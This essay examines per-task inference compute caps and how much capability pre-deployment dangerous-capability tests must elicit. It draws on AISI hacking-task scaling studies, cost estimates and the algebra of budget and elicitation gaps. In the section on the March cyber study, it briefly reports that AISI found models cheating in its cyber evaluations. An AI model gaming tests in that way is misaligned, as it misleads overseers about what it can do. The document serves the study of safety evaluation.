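# Per-task inference caps and how much capability pre-deployment testing must elicit

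## What a capability test claims, and where a compute cap enters

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company weighs the result when it decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, has mattered much more in these tests since the first "reasoning" models appeared in late 2024. Many models now do better on hard tasks when they can run for longer, so a test that stops a model early can understate the ability customers will later get. One possible remedy is to cap the compute a customer can use on each task at the amount the testers used.

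### How a dangerous-capability test works

Safeguards against misuse can block legitimate uses and delay a release, so a developer wants to know whether a given model needs them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says the purpose of dangerous-capability evaluations is to find this out. Researchers start with threat modelling, in which they ask how someone might cause severe harm and what ability in a model would make the difference. Their answer determines the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Someone then has to turn the threshold into a score on a test, and *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this step hard.

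As a harmless example, suppose a tennis club's accounts are wrong by £40, and the treasurer wants a model to find the faulty entry among a year's receipts. To measure this ability, a tester might collect a hundred sets of accounts, plant one error in each and record the answers. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. The software around it, the scaffold, lets it open files, run sums and keep notes, and feeds each result back so the model can take the next step. One continuous attempt, with all its reasoning and tool use, is a trajectory. The tester checks the entry the model names against the planted one, calculates the share of tasks solved and compares it with the threshold. A hacking test would use a practice network instead of receipts, and the answer might be a string of text that only a successful intruder could read.

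Every attempt at a task has to end at some point, so evaluators set a test budget, which is the most inference compute the model may use on one task, measured in tokens, money or time. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can end an attempt after a chosen number of seconds; the example in *setting limits*, a page of AISI's documentation, is 900. Inspect also has a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting for a connection or another shared resource. With only an ordinary time limit, a busy server would leave the model less time to work and make it look weaker than it is.

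Evaluators underestimate the model if the budget is too low, as AISI explains in its work on cyber tests, and pay for tokens that achieve nothing if it is too high. They also can't choose the budget freely. In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, listed limits on compute spending among the practical obstacles to realistic tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described sharply rising compute costs and, for some testers, far less time with each model before release.

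In an invented set of results for the tennis-club test, the model finds 20 of the 100 errors with 50,000 tokens per task, 60 with 500,000, 70 with 5 million and 71 with 50 million. A plot of success against compute is a capability curve, and the flat stretch at the end is a plateau. The per-task cap is the most tokens a treasurer may have the model use on one set of accounts after release. If the cap is 500,000 tokens and the evaluators stopped at 50,000, they missed 40 successes in every hundred tasks, and this shortfall is the budget gap. Testing is matched when the test budget is at least as large as the per-task cap.

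*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve instead of one score at one budget. It also cautions that a flat curve can mean either that more compute does not help or that the test setup kept the model from using it. For example, a scaffold that loses its notes after the first hundred receipts would flatten the tennis-club curve at any budget.

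That second possibility is a failure of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. METR warned in its protocol that it is easy to get a misleading result without deliberate effort at elicitation, and that even after some effort it may be unclear whether the model would perform much better in other circumstances. If the evaluators solve 60 sets of accounts at 500,000 tokens, and a treasurer with a better scaffold solves 80 at the same budget, the 20 that the evaluators missed are an elicitation gap, which remains even though the budgets are equal.

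Developers often use a low score to support an inability claim: the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies included evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, usually before deployment as well as during training and afterwards. But evaluators can observe only that a model fails at the tasks they chose, with the scaffold and compute budget they gave it. The inability claim leaves out all three qualifications, so whoever makes it has to explain why no user will do better.

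Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe how that reason can give way. They use "elicitation failure" for the case where a developer finds it harder to bring out what its model will be able to do in other hands, and they name three kinds of improvement that cause it:

- inference gain, from more compute at the time of use
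- systems gain, from better scaffolds, tools or narrow fine-tuning
- asset gain, from things the testers do not have, such as classified data

A per-task cap affects only the first of these three. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone can find a model's absolute ceiling, and says evaluators should instead ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Under that standard a cap would be directly relevant, because it would limit one of those resources for everyone who uses the model through the developer's own servers.

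### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Concern about inference compute entered governance through a separate question, which models the law should cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both rules use training compute as a proxy for capability.

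Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that the stand-in was failing. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, drew on earlier work on the trade-off between the two kinds of compute. Ten times more inference compute often improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. From this he took a rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten):

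effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

If a model with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, a tenth of the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should therefore perform roughly like one with 10^27 FLOP of training, far above both thresholds. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a reply to Ord from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

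Ord cautioned that many techniques for spending more inference compute hit plateaus, and that a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. But newer models were plateauing later. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

The essay gives no advice on how to test a deployed system. The closest it comes is a passage on whether lawmakers could count inference compute towards the threshold. Ord saw serious problems with that because the existing rules target "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas the new threshold would depend on what somebody does with the model. A per-task cap is a rule about use in this sense.

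In the revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which GovAI published in October 2025, Ord (2025) advises regulators to take inference scaling into account when they assess a model's risk. He argues that a model's performance in a single forward pass (one run through the network, with no reasoning tokens) is not enough to go on if the developer serves the model with a lot of inference compute, or if people could use it that way. He also suggests that regulators might rely more on capability evaluations that assume "significant inference compute budgets", which he thinks the EU's AI Act would permit and California's recent law, SB 53, would not. He does not specify how large these budgets should be or tie them to what customers can buy, and "could use" may well cover more compute than the developer sells.

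### Piochi's two linked reforms

Caparelli Piochi makes this connection in *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The paper starts from the same mismatch as Ord and divides it into three gaps.

The first, "threshold decoupling", is the problem Ord describes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The second, "evaluation staleness", is the one that matters for a compute cap, because an evaluation at a fixed inference budget cannot show what a model can do if its developer later deploys it at a higher one. Caparelli Piochi points out that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times their size at standard settings. The third, "reasoning opacity", is that auditors often cannot read a model's hidden reasoning and cannot rely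 on its visible reasoning to reflect how it produced the answer.

Caparelli Piochi proposes a reform for each gap. For opacity, developers would log full reasoning traces in high-risk applications. The other two reforms go together. A developer would declare the maximum reasoning budget per call that anyone can configure at deployment, with signed specifications and logs as verification, and dangerous-capability evaluations would run at that budget. He wants both written into technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and says that neither needs a research breakthrough. The declaration applies where the provider controls the servers. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he asks only for disclosure in the model's documentation, since no provider can hold those users to a limit.

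The abstract of *The Inference Gap* slightly overstates the paper's novelty in claiming that existing frameworks do not address these gaps. Ord's October report had already noted that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to account for inference compute. The paper adds a definite number to test at, the top of the range on sale.

### Which budget moves

Matched testing requires a test budget at least as large as the per-task cap. Suppose a company sells up to 5 million tokens per set of accounts, but its evaluators stopped testing at 500,000. The evaluators can rerun the test at 5 million, but they would bear the extra cost and the release may be delayed. Or the company can limit customers to 500,000 until someone has tested further, but customers would go without the extra ten successes in a hundred.

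Caparelli Piochi proposes the first, which is to find out what level users can reach and test at that level. Ord, Brown and Tommaso Cerruti lean toward the same approach but don't give a number. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown wants safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use, and Cerruti's article on Hugging Face is titled "Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute".

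The second direction, limiting users to what evaluators tested, appears to have no published advocate. Goemans and colleagues come close when they suggest that a company's internal policies might require additional review for models with extended reasoning, but such a review would not itself limit users. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage, including all the parts of such a rule: token accounting for each request, reporting of capability evaluations, and rate limits, which cap how much one caller can use in a given period. Ansari rates all three as already in commercial production in some form, but none of the twenty mechanisms combines them by setting a user's limit at the budget of a test.

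Testing up to the level users can reach works only if a cap already limits them, and for whole tasks there may not be one. Limiting users doesn't depend on an existing cap because it creates one.

### Per call and per task

Caparelli Piochi's declaration covers the reasoning budget per call. A call is one request to the model and one reply. An agent is a model working through a scaffold, and he notes that a single agentic task can involve hundreds of calls.

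In the tennis-club example, suppose the developer declares a maximum of 50,000 tokens per call. A scaffold that calls the model 200 times, once for each batch of receipts and again for each check, can use 10 million tokens on one set of accounts. Evaluators who set every call to the declared maximum but stop after 20 calls will have used 1 million. They could truthfully say they tested at the highest setting on offer, even though customers could use ten times as many tokens on the same task. The declared figure limits the tokens used on a task only if something also limits the number of calls. The second reform's "maximum deployment inference budget" could be read as covering the whole task, but the declaration that is supposed to supply the number doesn't cover the whole task.

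The paper goes too far in the other direction when it describes agents' aggregate inference compute as far exceeding the model's training budget. That can be true of a whole deployment with millions of users, but hardly of one task. Ord gives ten trillion tokens as a typical amount of training text for a GPT-4-level model, which is a million times the 10 million tokens in the example.

Current commercial meters do not count usage by task either. According to Ansari, the large providers report input, output and reasoning tokens for each request, while OpenAI's rate limits apply to an organisation's requests and tokens per minute or per day. Given enough time, a user can spend any number of tokens on a single job without exceeding a per-minute limit. Spending limits have a similar weakness. According to a Microsoft post about its TokenOps system, the usual control is a monthly cap on an account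 key or a team, which takes effect only after the run that overspent has finished. TokenOps tracks and controls the cost of each run during the run. A run is probably the closest thing to a task that a provider can measure, though a user whose run has hit its limit can start another.

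## The logical argument: what follows if users can spend no more than testers did

Suppose a provider solves the metering problem and can stop every user at a fixed number of tokens per task. Suppose also that its evaluators tested the model with at least that many tokens per task, and the model mostly failed. A little algebra shows how much of the resulting safety claim the cap supports.

### How the shortfall splits into two gaps

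Let b be a budget in tokens per task. M(b) is the success rate evaluators reach when they allow the model b tokens. P*(b) is the best success rate anyone could reach on the same tasks with the same model and at most b tokens, using any scaffold and instructions. T is the test budget, and D is the largest budget users have.

The developer has measured M(T) and wants to know P*(D), the most any user could get. To see where the difference comes from, subtract P*(T) and add it back:

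P*(D) − M(T) = [P*(D) − P*(T)] + [P*(T) − M(T)]

The first bracket is the budget gap and the second is the elicitation gap.

In the tennis-club test, the evaluators find 20 of the 100 errors with 50,000 tokens, while the treasurer with the better scaffold finds 80 with 500,000. Assume that nobody could do better than this treasurer, and that the treasurer would have found 30 errors with 50,000 tokens. The budget gap accounts for 50 points of the 60-point shortfall, and the elicitation gap accounts for the other 10. The evaluators can't see this split. Their own score rises from 20 to 60 between the two budgets, so they would estimate the budget gap at 40 points.

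The company can close the budget gap by lowering the users' budget or raising the evaluators'. If it caps users at 50,000 tokens, the treasurer finds only 30 errors and the shortfall drops to 10 points. If the evaluators instead retest at 500,000 tokens, they find 60 errors to the treasurer's 80, a shortfall of 20 points. The shortfall is larger with retesting because, in this example, the better scaffold finds more extra errors at the higher budget.

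The argument assumes that skill and compute work together, which does seem to happen in some real cases. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, described one in a 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. After an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, people found they could also get the disproof from the public GPT-5.5. They had to ask it for a list of strategies and then steer it along a promising one. Brown guessed that a general scaffold could have done this without steering, by investigating every strategy on the list, for between $1,000 and $100,000. The people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, so the case is weaker evidence of what they would have found before anyone knew that.

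Nobody has to spend a whole budget. A treasurer allowed 5 million tokens can stop at 500,000 and keep the answer, so P*(b) never falls as b rises. If D ≤ T, then P*(D) ≤ P*(T), and the budget gap is zero or negative. Therefore:

P*(D) ≤ M(T) + [P*(T) − M(T)]

This result does not depend on a forecast or on any assumption about the shape of the capability curve. The success rate might jump at some untested budget above T, but no user can reach that budget. The cap does not reduce the elicitation gap, so the developer still has to estimate it or allow a margin for it.

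### Why evaluators should test at several budgets

The evaluators' own curve, M(b), can fall as the budget grows. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, with a series of budgets for each. Every run started afresh from the question. If an agent tried to finish early, the software prompted it to continue until it had used the budget. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or dropped, but for some agents it dropped from the start.

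Li and colleagues found two causes in individual tasks. Agents lost correct answers they had already reached because the growing record of their work interfered with their reasoning. A fresh run could also take a worse path by chance. The budget in their study measured the length of the text the agent carried forward, which is narrower than total tokens used. A real user also would not force an agent to continue after it had the answer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that P*(b) never falls, but it does mean that a single test at the largest budget could understate what the same evaluators would have found with a smaller one.

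*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found something similar for reasoning without long tool use, but only on tasks built to provoke it. Models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer, so the researchers designed five tasks to find out when accuracy fell.

The remedy is to test at several budgets up to the cap and use the highest score. This is legitimate because a user could also choose any of those budgets. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate capability slightly, which is the right direction to err for a safety claim.

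For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI let each trajectory run to a high limit and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. A success at 3 million tokens counts as a success at every larger budget, so the resulting curve cannot fall as the budget grows. In one version of the test, the software showed the model whether each submitted answer was correct and ended the trajectory at the first correct one. That suits an estimate of the most a user could get, since some users can also recognise success.

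One batch of long runs also gives a score for every lower budget. Evaluators may still want separate runs at the cap, because a model told it has 2 million tokens might plan differently from one told it has 50 million.

### Sampling error and a leaking cap

M(T) is a long-run average, but evaluators see only the score from a limited number of attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model could still give harmful answers after giving none in testing. The same arithmetic applies to failed attempts at a task. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, this upper limit is 0.57%.

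Tests of long tasks use far fewer attempts. AISI ran five trajectories per task, and if all five fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the true success rate for that task. Pooling results across many tasks narrows the range, but evaluators learn less from five attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of five different tasks.

The cap itself can fail too. Let D′ be the most that a determined user manages to spend on one task, perhaps by dividing it between accounts, and let m(T) be the score the evaluators actually observed. The full shortfall then has four parts:

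P*(D′) − m(T) = [P*(D′) − P*(D)] + [P*(D) − P*(T)] + [P*(T) − M(T)] + [M(T) − m(T)]

These are, from left to right, the leak through the cap, the budget gap, the elicitation gap and the sampling error. Matched testing guarantees only that the budget gap is not positive. It also introduces the leak, which could not arise without a cap. Without a cap, the developer has to know how the model behaves at untested budgets, whereas with one it has to know whether the cap works, which its engineers can investigate before release by trying to break it.

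### A worked case: 5% at 2 million tokens, 30% at 50 million

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gives a hypothetical example that fits this algebra. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. But in actual cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

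Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, or about 1.4 powers of ten. A gain of 25 points over that range is about 17.9 points per tenfold increase, or 5.4 per doubling:

success (%) = 5 + 17.9 × log₁₀(b / 2 million)

AISI's example doesn't include a threshold. If the developer's threshold is 20%, the line crosses it at 13.8 million tokens. The table uses this line as the evaluators' curve, sets the test budget equal to the cap and ignores sampling error. Its last column gives the elicitation gap that would bring users to the threshold, expressed as the equivalent increase in compute.

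| Cap and test budget | Success in the test | Distance from the 20% threshold | Compute increase that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | 15 points below | 6.9 times |
| 10 million tokens | 17.5% | 2.5 points below | 1.4 times |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 10 points above | already past it |

With a cap of 2 million, the developer can claim that no user will reach 20% without getting 15 points more out of the model than the evaluators did at the same budget. That would take a scaffold that helps as much as nearly seven times the compute. With a cap of 10 million, the developer can make the same kind of claim, but a scaffold that helps as much as 1.4 times the compute would defeat it. The developer would need very good evidence about its elicitation to rely on so small a margin.

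With a cap of 50 million, the developer can't claim that the model lacks the capability, because the evaluators got past the threshold. The developer then needs either stronger safeguards or a lower cap. If it had tested only at 2 million but allowed users 50 million, it would have reported 5% while users could reach at least 30%.

Even in the safest row, sampling error could prevent the developer from claiming to be under the threshold at 2 million tokens. If the 5% came from one success in 20 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 21.6% (again at 95% confidence). With five successes in 100 attempts, the upper limit is 10.2%.

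The 17.5% in the middle row also comes from the straight line. If most of the gain comes early, the real curve lies above the line between its two ends, and the model might pass 20% at 5 million tokens. A developer that wants a cap of 10 million therefore needs a measured score at 10 million, which it could get from the records of the 50-million-token runs.

The cap and the test also have to count tokens in the same way. An agent resends much of its earlier conversation to the model with every call, and the provider can store, or cache, the repeated part. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, included cached input in its total. It notes that excluding cached input would shift a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. The shift is harmless when researchers are studying the shape, but it matters for a cap, because a limit of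 10 million tokens that excludes cached input may allow far more work than one that includes it.

Another problem with a cap set in dollars is that it allows more tokens as prices fall. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) suggested that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. The developer would have to lower the cap as prices fell or retest at the number of tokens the cap now allowed.

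### How much depends on the cap

Brown gave No Priors two examples of how much the benefit of extra compute varies by task. Someone who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born will do no better after a week's thought than after five seconds, and the same is largely true of a model without access to a reference, although a little reasoning helps it at first. More time does help with a sudoku, because a solver can try random numbers and check whether they fit, and with enough time will solve any puzzle.

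On the Lincoln question, the capability curve soon flattens, so P*(D) and P*(T) are equal even if users have a thousand times the evaluators' budget. A cap then adds nothing to the safety claim. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a measured example on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model plateaued within the budget evaluators normally use.

A low score on the sudoku shows only that the solver ran out of budget, so it can support a claim of inability only if there is a limit on what users spend. AISI describes a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. The gains from compute appear to be largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Hacking is therefore probably more like solving a sudoku, where extra compute helps, than recalling Lincoln's birthday, where it helps little. Laboratory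 work, where a result can take days to come back, may be closer to the birthday question.

The slope of the curve at the cap roughly measures how much a user could gain by evading the cap. In the worked case, a user who does so and doubles the budget gains 5.4 points, whereas they would gain nothing if the curve had truly plateaued.

However, evaluators can observe a plateau only in M(b), and P*(b) might still be rising. If it is, a user with a better scaffold and no cap could perform well above the measured plateau, while a capped user could not exceed P*(T). So a cap has some value as insurance even where the measured curve is flat, and that value depends on how much the developer trusts its own scaffold.

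### Three strategies and what each assumes

If the cap equals the test budget, the safety argument requires that users cannot exceed the cap, and that the elicitation gap and sampling error combined are smaller than the margin between the test result and the threshold. As with any capability test, the test tasks must also resemble the dangerous ones. The developer doesn't need to know how the model behaves above the cap.

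Testing above the cap provides a margin for error. If the provider caps users at 2 million tokens and evaluators test at 10 million, the evaluators score 17.5% in the worked case, still under the threshold. The claim then holds even if a flaw in the cap lets a user spend five times the permitted compute. It also holds if a user's scaffold achieves as much with 2 million tokens as the evaluators' does with 10 million, provided that compute can substitute for skill.

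Giving testers extra tokens often can't make up for a user's better data or scaffold. No number of tokens will give testers classified data that only the user has, and some scaffolds may complete tasks that the evaluators' scaffold would fail at any budget. The extra tokens also make testing more expensive, since each trajectory may use five times as many.

A developer can instead set a lower threshold to allow for weak elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, recommends "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" for this purpose. It also recommends that the developer document the elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. On the straight line in the worked case, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% is as strict as keeping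 it at 20% and testing at 3.6 times the cap. Lowering the threshold uses fewer tokens, but someone has to know how steep the curve is.

The remaining strategy, which Brown proposes, has no cap. Evaluators run the model at budgets they can afford, fit a curve and extend it to the largest budget a dangerous user might have. In his slides, Brown says that safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference, and he concludes that evaluations "should project test-time compute". He told No Priors that AISI's results make this plausible, because performance rose gradually over 100 million tokens instead of jumping. He acknowledged that little research had been done on such projections.

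By his figures, a projection might have to reach from $100 to $10 million, a factor of 100,000, or five powers of ten. Over that distance, the line in the worked case climbs from 5% at 2 million tokens to 94%. A little further on it passes 100%, which is impossible, so it has to bend somewhere, and short runs may not show where. The same line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens, so evaluators limited to half a million per task would record no successes and have nothing to project from.

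Sampling error also grows as evaluators extrapolate further beyond the budgets they tested. Suppose they make 200 independent attempts at 2 million tokens and another 200 at 10 million, and score 5% and 17.5%. A straight line through the two scores, with tokens on a log scale, gives 30% at 50 million. Even if the trend is perfectly straight, the 95% range around that estimate runs from about 19% to 41%, which includes the 20% threshold. If they instead made 200 attempts at 50 million and scored 30%, the range would be about 24% to 36%.

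Goemans and colleagues say it is currently difficult to make forecasting "load-bearing" for safety, meaning that a decision could rest on it. They think forecasting is most promising for gains from inference compute, where researchers are beginning to find regular scaling laws, and less promising for gains from better scaffolds. AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods to do so.

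Tommaso Cerruti's proposal in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* is broader than Brown's. Cerruti wants evaluators to treat compute as part of the threat model, because a model that looks safe under a limited test may not be safe against someone who spends more on compute. An attacker might generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack, or put extra compute wherever it seems to be helping, and a large enough reward would justify the expense. Evaluators would assess several levels of adversary effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim applies.

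In the worked case, Cerruti's label might be "under 20% for anyone who uses up to 10 million tokens per task." Evaluators could truthfully attach it to a model with no cap, but readers would then have to guess how many users stay within 10 million. If a cap at that level holds, every user on the provider's servers stays within it. For models that anyone can download, readers still have to guess, and projection is the only one of the three strategies left.

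A cap can also make projection easier. If the provider caps users at 50 million tokens per task and evaluators can test with only 10 million, the evaluators have to project across a factor of five instead of 100,000. They must again assume the curve's shape, but over this shorter range an error is likely to be smaller, and a few full-length runs could check the assumption.

### How long a test would have to last

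Brown sees a problem that more money wouldn't solve. He told No Priors that the only way to be sure what a model can do after running for one month, or six, is to run it for that long. Evaluators can run a hundred tasks in parallel, but not the steps of one trajectory, because each step depends on the one before.

OpenAI was releasing a model every two or three months, by his account, and competition discouraged delay. Users have already discovered some abilities only after release. When a command for giving an agent a long-running goal came out, people started jobs that took more than a week, and they took a week to realise how much it could do.

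Brown declined to say whether companies should release models without such tests. But a per-task cap would give the test an end point. Assuming a speed of 100 tokens a second, a model needs about five and a half hours to write 2 million tokens and almost six days to write 50 million. An agent usually uses much of its token budget for reading, which is faster, so many runs would finish sooner. But an agent can also wait hours for a program to finish without using any tokens, so the provider would have to limit time as well as tokens to guarantee an end date.

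Even a finite test can take too long. If a company wants to sell month-long runs, matched testing takes at least a month, and longer if the evaluators find a fault in their scaffold and must restart. The company could release the model with a cap of 2 million tokens, continue testing at 10 million while customers use it, and raise the cap if the results allow. Only customers who want the longest runs would have to wait. But if the company releases a new model every two or three months, those customers might get month-long runs only shortly before the next model replaces this one.

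## Experiments that vary the compute allowed per task

How much a cap matters depends on how steeply a model's success rises with compute, and evaluators can only find that out by letting models run for longer than usual. AISI did this in three studies in 2026. The first used hacking tasks, the second used a wider set of benchmarks, and the third estimated how long a task a model can complete at different compute budgets. The results show what evaluators would have reported if they had stopped below, at or above a given cap.

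### Hacking tasks at up to 50 million tokens

In the March study, AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is roughly one reply from the model and the action that goes with it. Attempts this long overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. AISI therefore used compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary, and Irregular did something similar.

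Extra budget rarely helped earlier models much, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. The newest models in the study effectively used budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, no model succeeded with 10 million tokens, but at least one did with 50 million.

If users were capped at 10 million tokens per task, a test with the same cap would miss these late successes, but users couldn't reach them either. If users had 50 million tokens and evaluators stopped at 10 million, the evaluators would list as unsolved about one task in twelve that a user could solve. Testing at 50 million tokens when the cap is 10 million would show what users could do if the cap failed and they used five times the limit.

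The 8% counts tasks that went from never solved to solved at least once, not the rise in the average success rate. A task solved in one attempt out of five adds only a fifth as much to the average as a task solved every time. A bigger budget can also make a model more reliable on tasks it already solved sometimes, which raises the average but not the 8%. For a safety claim, the newly solved tasks are probably more important, since they may include a kind of attack that no model managed before.

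AISI later found that the latest models scored higher with budgets above 100 million than with 50 million. A cap of 50 million would therefore stop users at a point where more compute would still improve results, which would give them a reason to get around the cap.

AISI cautioned that it could not tell how much of the gain in the March results came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although the same type of scaffold helped older models less. It also made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes in tests like these may not be real hacks. A longer run could give a model more time to find a way to cheat as well as to solve the task.

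*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examined completed runs to see which would have succeeded under a lower limit, so each comparison involved the same model doing the same work. On Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, success rose with both dollars and tokens per task, though very unevenly. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some other models. If that difference held more widely, a cap would hinder attackers more than defenders, but one benchmark on each side is weak evidence that it does.

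### What a test at the cap costs

At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI's suite has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Five attempts at each task would cost about $3,500 in total. Even at $60 per attempt, those 355 attempts would cost $21,300, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

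This sum covers the tokens for one model with one scaffold. It excludes the staff who build the tasks, keep practice networks running for long sessions and read the transcripts. It also excludes longer tests, such as attempts on AISI's simulated corporate network, which use up to 100 million tokens and cost about $80 each, or about $800 for ten. A developer that tests several versions of a model before release has to pay again for each one.

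Five attempts per task is also a small sample. Running twenty would raise the cost for the 71 tasks to about $14,200, and even if all twenty attempts at a task failed, its true success rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

Raising the cap also raises the cost. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. At the cost per token of AISI's runs, a cap that high would mean spending $200 per attempt and about $71,000 for the 355 attempts.

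AISI built optstop, a tool that stops running attempts once an estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool cut planned runs by between 57% and 97% on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. It would probably save less on safety tests, because evaluators there often want to know whether success is zero or merely rare, and optstop is designed to collect more data when estimated success falls below 1%. AISI also expects smaller savings when evaluators plan few attempts.

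Evaluators could also save money by choosing a smaller budget. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $100. This figure is very high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. That makes sense for someone measuring capability on limited funds, but a matched test has to continue to the cap even if the low point comes earlier, because an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to spend more.

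### Gains across seven benchmarks

Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues at AISI took the comparison beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, jobs done by typing commands at a computer terminal
- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects
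- FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many subjects
- HealthBench, medical questions, from which they used only the hard ones

Every model used the same scaffold and attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The researchers also reused AISI's earlier data from two hacking tests, covering ten models on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on the simulated corporate network.

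The table compares the six models' average success at the top of the usual published budgets with that at the study's limits. The fourth column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the gap between the two budgets varies widely.

| Benchmark | From usual budget to study's limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
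| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | most of the newer ones |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | all six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | one without feedback, two with |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

Per tenfold increase in compute, TerminalBench improved more than Humanity's Last Exam. It gained only 1.3 points, compared with 12, but from an increase in compute of less than 50%. The starting point matters just as much as the size of the increase. AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table shows only small gains, probably because most of the improvement came below the top of the published range. TerminalBench's time limits, for example, correspond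 to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. A developer that let users have 10 million tokens would miss a good deal of capability if it tested near the bottom of that range, but little if it tested near the top.

The paper's margins on these average gains are almost as large as the gains themselves, at ±11.0 points on FrontierMath and ±10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so the 11.7-point gain is about 1.4 problems. The newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

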